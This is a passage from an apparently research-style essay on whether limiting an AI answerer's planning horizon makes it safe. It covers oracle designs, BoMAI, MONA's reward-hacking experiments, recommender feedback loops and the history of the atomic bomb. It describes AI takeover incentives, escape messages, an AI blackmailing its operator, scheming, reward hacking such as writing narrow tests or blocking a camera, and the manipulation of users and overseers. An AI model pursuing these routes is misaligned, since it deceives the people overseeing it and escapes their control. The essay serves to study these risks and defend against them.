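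One step in the model is the time a takeover takes, not a year, and this matters more than the exact figures. With a shutdown risk of 1 per cent a year and C at zero, the threshold is 15 years if takeover takes a year. If it takes a day, the risk per step is far smaller and the threshold is about 270 days. If it takes an hour, the threshold is about 55 days. A more capable system does more in each hour, so a one-year limit that was safe for one generation of answerers might be unsafe for the next.

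An intermediate horizon can also be worse than either extreme. Saklakov represents a system that shares human values by assigning takeover a loss so large that no reward outweighs it. Suppose the loss comes at step 40 because the damage takes that long to spread. A system that looks ahead 14 steps or fewer leaves people in control because takeover has no net benefit within that time, and one that looks ahead 40 steps or more does so because it takes the loss into account. A system that looks ahead 15 to 39 steps takes over, because it takes the benefit into account but not the loss. Shortening the horizon of a well-designed answerer could therefore make it more dangerous before making it safer, so the builder would need to know where the dangerous range lies.

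The usual reply is to set the horizon well below the range, at a single answer. That makes the lower edge of the range less important, but it removes most of the screening.

### Can people manage without long-horizon systems?

A tight limit works as a safeguard only if people are willing to accept it. If systems with long horizons were much more useful, companies and governments that kept to short horizons would fall behind, and the long-horizon systems would end up with the power anyway.

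Barak and Edelman argue that this is unlikely. Their short-term goals are tasks like designing a bridge or writing a program, where people can judge the product on its own merits. Their long-term goals are tasks like setting a ten-year company strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until it has run its course. They say humans would lose control only if systems with long-term goals were the only powerful ones in several key fields. Otherwise, a long-horizon AI would be competing against people who have short-horizon AIs to help them. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI.

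They expect the human-led firm to stay competitive because skill at processing information brings diminishing returns at long range. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast lengthens. They see the same pattern in careers. Among Swedish men who took army entrance tests, doctors average 7.4, economists 7, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, although these executives earn about three times as much as the doctors.

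The Swedish figures are weak evidence of how a machine far outside the human range would do, because they compare people within a fairly narrow range of ability and firms choose their leaders partly for qualities that the tests don't measure. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range plan that gives it a decisive advantage, while Barak and Edelman's argument requires every such plan to fail. Another disputed the idea that scientists work towards short-term goals. Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for example, looked uncertain for a long time before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

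The essay also dates from the GPT-3 period and relies on the limited success of reinforcement learning outside games. Developers have since used reinforcement learning widely on language models, which weakens that part of the argument.

Barak and Edelman's conclusion is still plausible for most questions people ask an answerer. Someone who wants a bridge design or a diagnosis loses little if the system ignores the next century. But they include systems that drive cars and trade shares among their short-term AIs, so a short-term AI in their sense may be very much an agent. Judging whether an answer is dangerous is also one of the tasks that benefit most from looking far ahead, so with a short-horizon answerer people would have to do more of it themselves.

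### Ending the system's concern with the episode

A capable enough system might do great damage within hours, in which case even a one-day limit would give no assurance. The best reply is that a limit protects people by ensuring that the system gains nothing from doing damage, whatever it is able to do. That works only if none of the system's effects on the outside world can raise its score before the score is final. Two designs try to ensure this by dividing the system's operation into episodes.

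In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the system may be arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and could send at least one message that would lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth answerer can choose only from a short list of answers that its makers have checked. The makers might, for instance, estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

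In one example, the system must choose from a list the company whose shares will do best over the next week. People act on the answer, and after the week passes, the system receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on how its chosen company ranked, and the episode ends. With ten companies, the best earns 1, the third best earns 7/9 and the worst earns 0.

The reward has to be episodic because several harmless messages can combine into a dangerous one. A system whose reward depended on many answers could send an escape plan in instalments. Separate answerers can do the same if their rewards are pending at the same time. Suppose the makers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possibilities, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one answerer for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Some of the 1,024 pairs may be dangerous even if all 32 messages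 are safe on their own. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise settling the first answerer's reward before asking the second, which requires questions whose parts people can check separately.

The safety of this design follows almost immediately from its assumptions, since the system can't choose an escape message that isn't on the list. The list provides most of the safety, and the episode limit prevents the system from getting around it. An answerer like this could screen for harm within the week if its makers included harm in the reward, but a week is still long enough for its answer to change what people do.

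Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, close off the outside world more thoroughly. Their system, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the system gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps.

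BoMAI chooses whatever it expects to earn the most reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the rewards are final. Even a system that could work out how to take over the world would earn no extra reward in that episode by doing so. Holtman's influence diagrams lead to the same conclusion, because no path runs from the system's choices through the outside world to its current reward.

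The system has to learn this, though, and its evidence also fits another theory. The operator's rewards have always matched the numbers stored in the computer's memory, so BoMAI might infer that the stored number is what counts. It might then consider persuading the operator to go out and arrange for somebody to alter the memory later. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a good diagram of influences doesn't guarantee good behaviour from a system that must work out the diagram for itself.

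Their remedy is to make BoMAI favour theories that need little computer memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that a theory that tracks only the room needs less memory than one that also tracks events outside. They call a theory benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. They prove that as the penalty on memory use becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign theories approaches 1. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would.

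The proof assumes that the room lets no information out, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that the true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers. It also relies on an assumption about memory, which can be tested, and Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for it. Among programs that scored above the median on a set of standard reinforcement-learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This is far from showing that the assumption holds for theories of the whole world.

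"Eventually" is also a serious qualification, since the theorem doesn't give a date. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which restates the result, offers only informal arguments about the period before the result holds. One is that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

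Cohen and colleagues also consider whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward, since it has no stake in the outside world to deter it. In the 2020 conference version of the paper, they reply that the operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing once outside, because BoMAI can act there only through the operator. This seems right for threats the operator recognises. It is less reassuring when the operator leaves with an answer that seems useful but isn't safe, which is the case hazard screening is for.

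The proof wouldn't cover an answerer whose reward depended on harm in the outside world over a month, because the reward would still be undecided after the door opened. The makers could instead ask the operator to rate each answer's expected long-run harm before leaving the room, much like the expert panel with its one-hour rating. BoMAI would then have no incentive to influence the later years, but it would have an incentive to make its answer look harmless to the operator. Cohen and colleagues accept a version of this problem, in which a system that people reward for solutions aims for convincing ones, and these are correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference.

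### Cooperation between short-sighted systems

Even if each system considers only its own episode, a series of them might behave like a single far-sighted planner. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post about systems that don't trade present reward for future reward, gives the example of a button that adds 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A short-sighted system should press it every time.

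But suppose the system is one of a long series of near-identical copies and treats its own choice as evidence about what the previous copy chose. If it presses, the previous copy probably pressed too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, the previous copy probably refrained, so it expects 0. Refraining looks better, even though the system still counts only its own episode. An answerer reasoning this way might pass over the best reply today for one that leaves readers a little more trusting, on the assumption that the other copies are doing the same.

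A system's uncertainty about which episode it is in can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every system after episode 1,000. A system that assigns a probability of more than 10 per cent to being one of those later systems expects to lose more than 1 point by pressing, so it refrains.

The post suggests building systems with a deliberately "dumb decision theory". Such a system would always betray copies of itself, never doubt which episode it was in, and never turn itself into a different kind of system. The last requirement is difficult because systems that cooperate with their copies get more reward, which gives a system that can modify itself a reason to drop the rule against cooperating. A commenter replied that the most common kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards individual actions, teaches reward-seeking systems to betray their copies anyway,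 and that cooperation is more likely when developers select among whole systems by their overall results.

An AI could also make such deals with parties other than its copies. In February 2026 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considered a reward-seeking system that receives an outside offer, such as a rival country's promise to reward it later for helping to disempower its developers. Redwood thought it "worryingly likely" that such systems would respond to distant incentives, and considered the available precautions somewhat unreliable. An episode limit ends the rewards that the developers control, but it can't prevent others from offering more.

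A system may also pursue a harmful goal without looking ahead at all. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that a system whose only goal was "do not press the button" would refrain in every episode and would be perfectly short-sighted. Its behaviour would look the same as a patient schemer's. A short horizon therefore isn't enough to show that an answerer is safe, and one also has to know what it is scoring.

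### Answers that make themselves true

No horizon limit can remove the remaining difficulty, which arises within a single answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a widely trusted answerer that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the answer.

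Suppose somebody asks such an answerer how likely it is that a town's bank will fail this month. If it replies "99 per cent", depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with that probability. If it replies "5 per cent", most depositors stay calm, and the bank fails with that probability, so either answer is exactly right. An answerer that loses points for the square of its error expects to lose 0.0099 with the first answer and 0.0475 with the second, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. If it takes the effects of its answer into account, it will reply "99 per cent" and cause the bank run.

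This answerer ignores everything beyond the month and has no interest in money, trust or survival, but it still picks the future that improves its score. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that the most predictable worlds may be ones with no living humans.

Armstrong and O'Rourke deal with the problem by sometimes hiding the answer. In their counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally prevents anyone from reading the prediction. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward when people do read the prediction, so, like Holtman's oracle, it learns to answer as if nobody would read it.

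They tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 makes 7.8 if the network publishes a prediction of 6, while a published prediction of 10.5 would come true. As intended, the network learned to predict the profit a company would make if the prediction stayed hidden, which is 6 in this example, so its error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

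For answerers whose predictions people always read, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking only questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. That rules out many questions about what people will do.

Hiding predictions can fail when there is more than one oracle. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a scenario in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody would read its own answer, but takes into account that people will read the other's. Each adjusts its prediction to the other's, and the two can settle only on a self-fulfilling prediction.

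A screening answerer can choose between two accurate answers because it scores harm. It would count the failure of the bank as a harm and reply "5 per cent", which is also what most of the town would want. But it would be using its answer to decide whether the bank survived. Somebody must also define which outcome is better, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out, and that brings back Armstrong's problem of competing values. Limiting the answerer to one month would not change this, since the bank would fail within the month.

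## Can a system be trained to stay short-sighted?

A system that computes a formula looks exactly as far ahead as N or γ allows, but developers train language models instead of programming them with a formula. The model produces answers, people or other programs rate them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the highly rated kinds more common. Developers can set the training horizon, but they have much less control over what the model learns to aim at.

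### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

Training with a one-hour horizon can still reward long-range forecasting. If someone asks the answerer how much coal the world will burn in 2060, it has to reason about 2060 to get a good rating.

Training an answerer to earn good ratings doesn't determine whether it also cares what happens in 2060. One system might give good answers only to earn the rating, while another might aim to stay in service for decades and give good answers because its makers would otherwise replace it. Both earn the same ratings, so the training doesn't favour either.

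In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls an aim like staying in service a beyond-episode goal, because it concerns what happens after the stretch of interaction that training rewards. Such goals could motivate scheming, in which a system behaves well during training to gain power later. Short-sighted training can't rule out these goals, but it can avoid rewarding a system for carrying out long plans.

### Rewarding one step at a time

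*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to train a system to stay short-sighted without making it useless at long tasks. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

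In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training pushes the system to choose the action at step i that makes this total as large as possible:

r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + …

MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's judgement:

r_i + A_i

Here r_i is the reward for the step itself. A_i is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer could be a person, a panel, a model trained on people's judgements or a written rule. The overseer may look as far ahead as they like, but the approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

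In a long exchange between an answerer and the waterworks engineer, ordinary training gives the third answer credit if the engineer gives a high rating after the tenth, no matter how the third answer helped bring that about. Under MONA, the third answer gets credit only for the value an overseer can see in it at the time. The system can still learn to prepare for later answers, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

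Farquhar and colleagues support this with a theorem about control incentives. A system has a control incentive over something if it could do better by controlling that thing directly. They prove that a system under ordinary training has control incentives over the current and all later states and rewards, while under MONA it has them only over the current state, reward and approval. The proof uses influence diagrams like Holtman's. Because MONA doesn't count later rewards, the diagram has no path from the system's choice through later states to a reward that counts.

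The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, but it doesn't show that the trained system will have matching aims. The objective also leaves an incentive to control the overseer's approval, for instance by making them believe that an action will turn out well. An answerer under MONA therefore gains nothing by preparing to deceive the overseer ten answers later, but it can still gain by deceiving them now.

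### What the experiments found

The researchers first tested MONA on a two-step programming task, using Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first step, the model reads a problem and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. Another model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. In the second step, the model writes a program, and its reward depends on how many of its own tests the program passes.

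One of the problems is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. Ten tests that all use isosceles triangles would be valid and correct, but a program that always replies "true" would pass them all.

Ordinary training taught the model to write simple tests of this kind. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model, but its programs did badly on thorough held-out tests, and the MONA model wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds. Models trained with both methods tried writing simple tests, but MONA didn't reinforce this because simple tests earned no more reward in the first step than thorough ones.

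Both methods used the same ratings, so the difference came from how far back the training passed credit. The setting was somewhat artificial, though. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, to leave room for improvement. They think this affected learning in subtle ways. The program's score also counted ten times as much as the test ratings, so a system that took both steps into account had a strong incentive to write worse tests.

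In another two-step task, on loan applications, ordinary training again produced a multi-step hack and MONA did not. In an auction game, the researchers expected ordinary training to teach two bidding systems to take turns winning at very low prices. The systems sometimes tried this, and their rewards jumped, but they settled into bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the learning setup. Still, a system may fail to learn a long plan even when training would reward it.

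An experiment on longer horizons used a small grid containing two blocks, a hole and a camera. The system is meant to push one block into the hole, which earns 1 point. The episode ends when the camera detects a block going in. If the system first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can put both blocks in the hole and earn 2 points. Each step subtracts 0.01 points, so blocking the camera gives a higher score as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

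With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the system did what the designers wanted. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the system needed a longer horizon to perform well, and the larger the errors, the longer the horizon it needed. Even with large errors, the system performed well at some horizon without blocking the camera.

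Builders with unreliable overseers would therefore be tempted to lengthen the horizon, but a longer horizon also makes the trick attractive. In the grid, the researchers could tell which horizons were safe because they knew what the trick looked like. They had also derived the approval from a system that already behaved as intended. Someone building an answerer to judge unfamiliar dangers would have neither advantage.

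The grid result comes mainly from calculating the best behaviour exactly, not from training a neural network. It shows which behaviour each horizon rewards, but not what a large model trained at that horizon would learn.

### When approval depends on what happened

In one of their language-model tasks, the researchers tried to improve the approval by finding out what each first step led to. A frozen model finished the episode, and the resulting score became the approval. The system in training could no longer cooperate with its later self, but it soon learned to write first steps that steered the frozen model into the same unwanted strategy. The multi-step hack returned, although each step still earned credit only for its own approval.

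Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval partly by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest method, the overseer asks whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. A less restrictive method has the overseer predict how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without seeing what it does next. Overseers can also delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, or run a simulation. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer plays out the whole episode in the real environment and assigns credit based on the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

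When a prediction market makes the prediction, traders may foresee that a trick will earn a high score and bet accordingly, without revealing the trick. This is a problem for hazard screening, because traders betting on the harm that officials will record after an answer will rate the answer as safe if they expect its harm to go unrecorded.

### What MONA does not fix

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can often spot a hack like this more easily than one spread over several steps. They advise builders to keep steps well below the size at which one could do unacceptable damage.

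This is a serious limitation for a screening answerer, because it is natural to treat each answer as one step, and a single answer can reveal a pathogen's genetic sequence. MONA reduces the answerer's incentive to scheme across many answers, but whether the answerer withholds the sequence still depends on whether the overseer recognises the danger when rating that answer.

A shorter horizon is also not guaranteed to lead to better or safer behaviour. The researchers construct a small example in which a system that looks one step ahead scores 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. A system might also accidentally take the first step of a hack because that step looks good by itself. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks. They add that a model with a stable "character" might pursue hacks that its training never rewarded.

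The method can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating, so Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They prove that MONA doesn't reduce performance if the overseer's approval is perfect, and that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the system does at least as well as the expert. The system can therefore outperform people, but it can't learn good strategies that its overseers fail to appreciate.

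They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

### A long horizon can return through the ratings

A system that chooses one step at a time can still optimize for results months away. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain how this can happen with recommender systems, which choose what a website shows its users. In 2016, YouTube's system estimated how long a user's whole session would last if it showed each video, then picked the video with the longest predicted session, without planning a sequence.

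But a company repeatedly deploys such a system, collects data on what users did and retrains the predictor. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop amounts to a standard method for finding the best long-run plan. If the predictions become accurate enough, the system behaves as if it had been trained with reinforcement learning on the whole session. They conclude that the system's horizon is best thought of as the longest horizon among the measures it optimises.

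A hypothetical answerer shows how the loop can build a plan. A town consults the answerer in January and July, and the answerer's makers record the town's accidents for the year. They train a predictor on these records, and the answerer always gives the answer with the lowest predicted harm. In January it can answer plainly, or add that the town should send its accident reports through the answerer. If the town does so, in July the answerer can pass the reports on or drop them.

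| January answer | July behaviour | Harm recorded over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No reports to handle | 5 |
| Asks for the reports | Passes them on | 6 |
| Asks for the reports | Drops them | 3 |

The first version passes on all the reports, except in a few random trials that the makers use to gather data. After the first retraining, the system answers plainly in January, because the predicted harm is 5 for a plain answer and 6 for asking for the reports. It has also learned that dropping reports in July lowers the recorded harm, so it does this in the few towns that send them. The next round of data includes this new July behaviour, so the predicted harm from asking for the reports falls to 3, and the system starts asking every town for them. Retraining has produced a two-step plan, although no version compared such plans, and the real number of accidents hasn't fallen.

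Carroll and colleagues caution that accurate long-term predictions are hard to obtain, that users change between rounds, and that companies filter and reorder what the system picks. They leave open how much these factors weaken the effect in practice.

The same problem could arise for an answerer trained on an expert panel's quick estimates of the harm over fifty years. If the experts rely on their own reasoning, the answerer learns to be far-sighted only in ways they understand. They might still reward it for staying influential if they believe people are safer consulting it. But if the developers check the panel's estimates against events and retrain on the corrected figures, they create the loop that Carroll and colleagues describe. The answerer then learns to produce whatever answers lower the recorded harm, whether or not the panel would have understood why.

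This happens faster when results arrive sooner. A developer who uses harm recorded after one month can repeat the loop twelve times a year, but would need fifty years to check a fifty-year forecast once. The long horizon is therefore most likely to return through measures that cover weeks or months.

Mistakes in assigning credit could also undermine short-sighted training. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example with two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Suppose that half the time the game swaps their moves before scoring them. Suppose also that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If Bob cooperates, Alice expects 3 from cooperating and 2.5 from betraying. If he betrays, she expects 2.5 from cooperating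 and 1 from betraying. She therefore cooperates, although she cares only about the current round. If a training system sometimes credited one answer with another's rating, an answerer might similarly learn to give a worse answer to help another answer score well.

Even a system that looks only one step ahead has some incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system with a one-step horizon chooses it, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. The researchers cite this problem as one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

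Other kinds of influence benefit the system only over longer horizons. In one example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first attempt −100 but rates such material +100 from then on, while leaving him alone earns 10 a step. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. In another constructed case, the system gains from influence only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one bad incentive and create another.

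### Does short-sighted training gain anything?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of short-sighted training in 2020, partly because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a system might learn to optimise on its own account whatever its training rewards. One argument against the method starts from some algebra. For any set of approval scores M, a trainer can construct rewards for ordinary training that lead to the same best behaviour:

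R = M(this action) − γ·M(best action in the next situation)

If an action has an approval of 8, the best next action has an approval of 10 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. A far-sighted system gets −1 now and expects a discounted 9 later, for a total of 8, which is the action's approval. Its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of a short-sighted system that maximises approval. A system may also need to reason about the long run to predict approval, so training it one step at a time doesn't necessarily make its thinking short-sighted.

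Training on approval also makes the overseer's job harder. If an AI assistant sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply and reward the assistant then, and the algorithm credits the earlier email. An overseer who trains by approval has to judge the email when the assistant sends it. This is a drawback for everyday work, but it matters much less for slow dangers, because nobody can wait 25 years to find out whether the chemist's method was safe. Both methods depend on predicting the harm, and approval at least leaves that prediction to people rather than to the system in training.

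Defenders reply that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in rewards. A system trained on a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person approving each move would probably not have approved of the circling. A small mistake in a reward can make an extreme plan score highest, but an overseer approving each step would have to be wrong about many steps for the system to follow such a plan.

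Critics answer that a person who notices the boat circling can just as easily correct the reward. In the programming experiment, however, the rater never noticed the narrow tests under either method, and the model learned to exploit them under ordinary training but not under MONA. This is good evidence that short-sighted training helps when overseers miss something, at least for hacks that need two steps. Such training doesn't help if a series of answers misleads an overseer who reads the whole exchange before rating each one, because every answer that contributed to the deception then earns high approval.

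### Pressure towards longer horizons

Hazard screening may itself encourage long-term goals. Developers train models to be harmless by rating short conversations, but Carlsmith points out that developers also want models to avoid harms that come much later. A developer wants the model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set it off for a decade, and not to poison the next century's drinking water while completing a short task.

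After such training, a model may have learned only to refuse requests about bombs, or it may refuse because it has learned to care about deaths ten years from now. The refusals look the same in a one-hour conversation, but in the second case the model has a beyond-episode goal, even if a benevolent one. The better a model generalises to unfamiliar slow dangers, the more plausible it is that it has learned a goal like this. Trainers who want to keep it short-sighted may have to accept that it will miss such dangers.

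People also have ordinary reasons to want systems with long-term goals. Carlsmith's example is a company that wants to be as profitable as possible in a year. He expects strong incentives to train systems that optimise directly for such goals, which he thinks makes beyond-episode goals more likely.

Carlsmith doesn't think long tasks always require such training. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and don't know how. You could use an AI that cares only about your immediate reaction to each step it suggests. If you can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to earn your approval is to suggest steps that lead to the money. It produces a long-range plan that you couldn't have made yourself, although it doesn't care whether the plan works. If it can fool you, you get a plan that looks good but fails, which he considers different from a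 plan designed to help the AI take over.

The same arrangement could let a short-sighted answerer help with a long project, but only when people can judge each step. Carlsmith accepts that some tasks may be too hard for people to check, that developers may lack the control over a system's goals that the arrangement needs, and that someone could fairly easily turn a capable short-sighted system into a dangerous long-term one. He also accepts that training directly for long-term goals may work better, and he suspects people will do it even where they could avoid it.

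Farquhar and colleagues described the same trend in 2025, as developers increasingly trained language models with rewards that span several steps. Their version of MONA with an adjustable horizon shows how a developer could give in to competitive pressure gradually. The developer chooses a number M, and training counts rewards from the next M steps before relying on the overseer's approval. Raising M usually improves performance, so a developer whose rival has just released a stronger system has an immediate reason to raise it. A higher M also usually gives the model more room to hack its reward.

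The longer horizon would also score better on the usual measure of performance. In the programming experiment, the model that wrote narrow tests and bad programs had the higher measured reward. A company choosing between the two models by reward would have released the worse one, and could have caught the mistake only with the thorough tests that the researchers had held back. A company can write such tests for a triangle problem. For an answerer that judges harm over decades, the equivalent would be a record of what its answers had led to over that time.

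## Which dangers take longer to arrive than a short horizon would see?

Nuclear physics is the usual example of a slow danger, because decades passed between its harmless-looking beginnings and the atomic bomb. Whether a short horizon would have missed the danger depends on its latency, the time between when a piece of knowledge is disclosed and when the harm it makes possible occurs. For the bomb, the latency was between about five and 49 years, depending on which discovery one starts from.

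### From radioactivity to the bomb

The table dates the harm to August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For each step, the last column lists which limits, out of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 25 years, would have reached that date, counting from that step.

| Step | Date | Time to August 1945 | Limits that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becquerel discovers radioactivity | 1896 | 49 years | None |
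| Chadwick discovers the neutron | 1932 | About 13 years | 15, 25 |
| Szilard thinks of a chain reaction | September 1933 | Just under 12 years | 15, 25 |
| Hahn and Strassmann split uranium | December 1938 | Under 7 years | 10, 15, 25 |
| Joliot's group estimates the neutrons released | April 1939 | Just over 6 years | 10, 15, 25 |
| Frisch and Peierls calculate that a bomb needs only kilograms of uranium-235 | Spring 1940 | Just over 5 years | 10, 15, 25 |

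Szilard kept his idea secret, and so did Frisch and Peierls. Those two rows therefore show what a limit would have done if somebody had asked an answerer and it had worked out the same thing. The table also makes the large assumption that the answerer could have predicted the bomb.

Nuclear physics as a whole took decades to lead to a bomb, but fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, took less than seven years. In December 1938, a ten-year limit would have been long enough to include the bomb. A five-year limit would have missed it at every step, though at the last step by only a few months. That limit would not have reached August 1945 until August 1940, and by then American physicists had already begun to withhold their papers on fission.

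A discount reduces the weight of later harms gradually instead of ignoring everything past a cutoff. With γ = 0.9 per year, an answerer would have given the atomic bombings of 1945 about half the weight of an immediate harm in December 1938, about a quarter in 1932, and about 0.6 per cent in 1896.

One disclosure can also lead to several dangers that arrive at different times. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) mention in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of reactions to the discovery, that scientists knew before 1903 that radium caused burns. A ten-year limit applied in 1896, when radioactivity was discovered, would have covered the burns but not the atomic bomb.

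The date of a discovery can depend partly on luck. According to Physics Today (2015), Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934. They split nuclei without realising it and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody showed this until Hahn and Strassmann found barium in their samples four years later. A capable answerer asked in 1934 to explain Fermi's results might have revealed fission five years before the war instead of nine months before it.

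The delay of under seven years depended on the war as well as the physics. The United States spent about two billion dollars on the bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and a country at peace might have taken much longer.

### What people expected at the time

Scientists had been talking about the danger for most of those 49 years. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Nobody could say when they would come. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would soon control atomic energy, but allowed that it might take a century. Two years later the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the moon, but the bomb came 24 years before the first moon landing.

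In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". He had good reasons. His colleagues at Cambridge had split lithium nuclei with protons, but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction, so the machine used far more energy than it released. But he was less certain than the remark suggests. Around 1930 he had told a British defence official that such experiments might one day matter to the country, and in 1936 he said that slow neutrons would open up new possibilities if somebody could produce enough of them using little energy.

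Niels Bohr was more pessimistic. He said in 1936 that controlled nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Badash and colleagues explain that both sides were considering whether anyone could make known processes efficient enough. No scientist was prepared to believe that an atom could break into large pieces.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, came closest to predicting the bomb. After hearing of Rutherford's remark, he realised that a reaction set off by one neutron might release two, which could set off two more reactions, and so on. He applied for a patent in 1934 and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

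Historians disagree about the purpose of Szilard's patent. Badash and colleagues write that he wanted to prevent others from turning the idea into a weapon. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks he mainly wanted the British authorities to take an interest and pay for research, according to Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, leaves the question open and adds that the patent achieved neither purpose.

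Wellerstein also warns against interpreting the patent in light of the bomb that came later. In the patent, Szilard said only that a chain reaction would be possible if some reaction took in one neutron and released more than one. Nobody knew of such a reaction at the time, and several that Szilard proposed could not have worked. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable.

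Even Szilard lost faith in the chain reaction. In late December 1938, after the elements he thought most promising had failed to produce one, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. Hahn and Strassmann had already found the barium that led to the discovery of fission. When Szilard heard about fission a month later, he cabled London to disregard his letter. An answerer that looked ahead without limit but knew no more physics than Szilard might have made the same mistake.

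### The quarrel over publishing

Once physicists knew that uranium could split, the next question was how many neutrons, if any, each fission released. A chain reaction can continue only if those neutrons cause, on average, at least one more fission. In January 1939 Szilard asked Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

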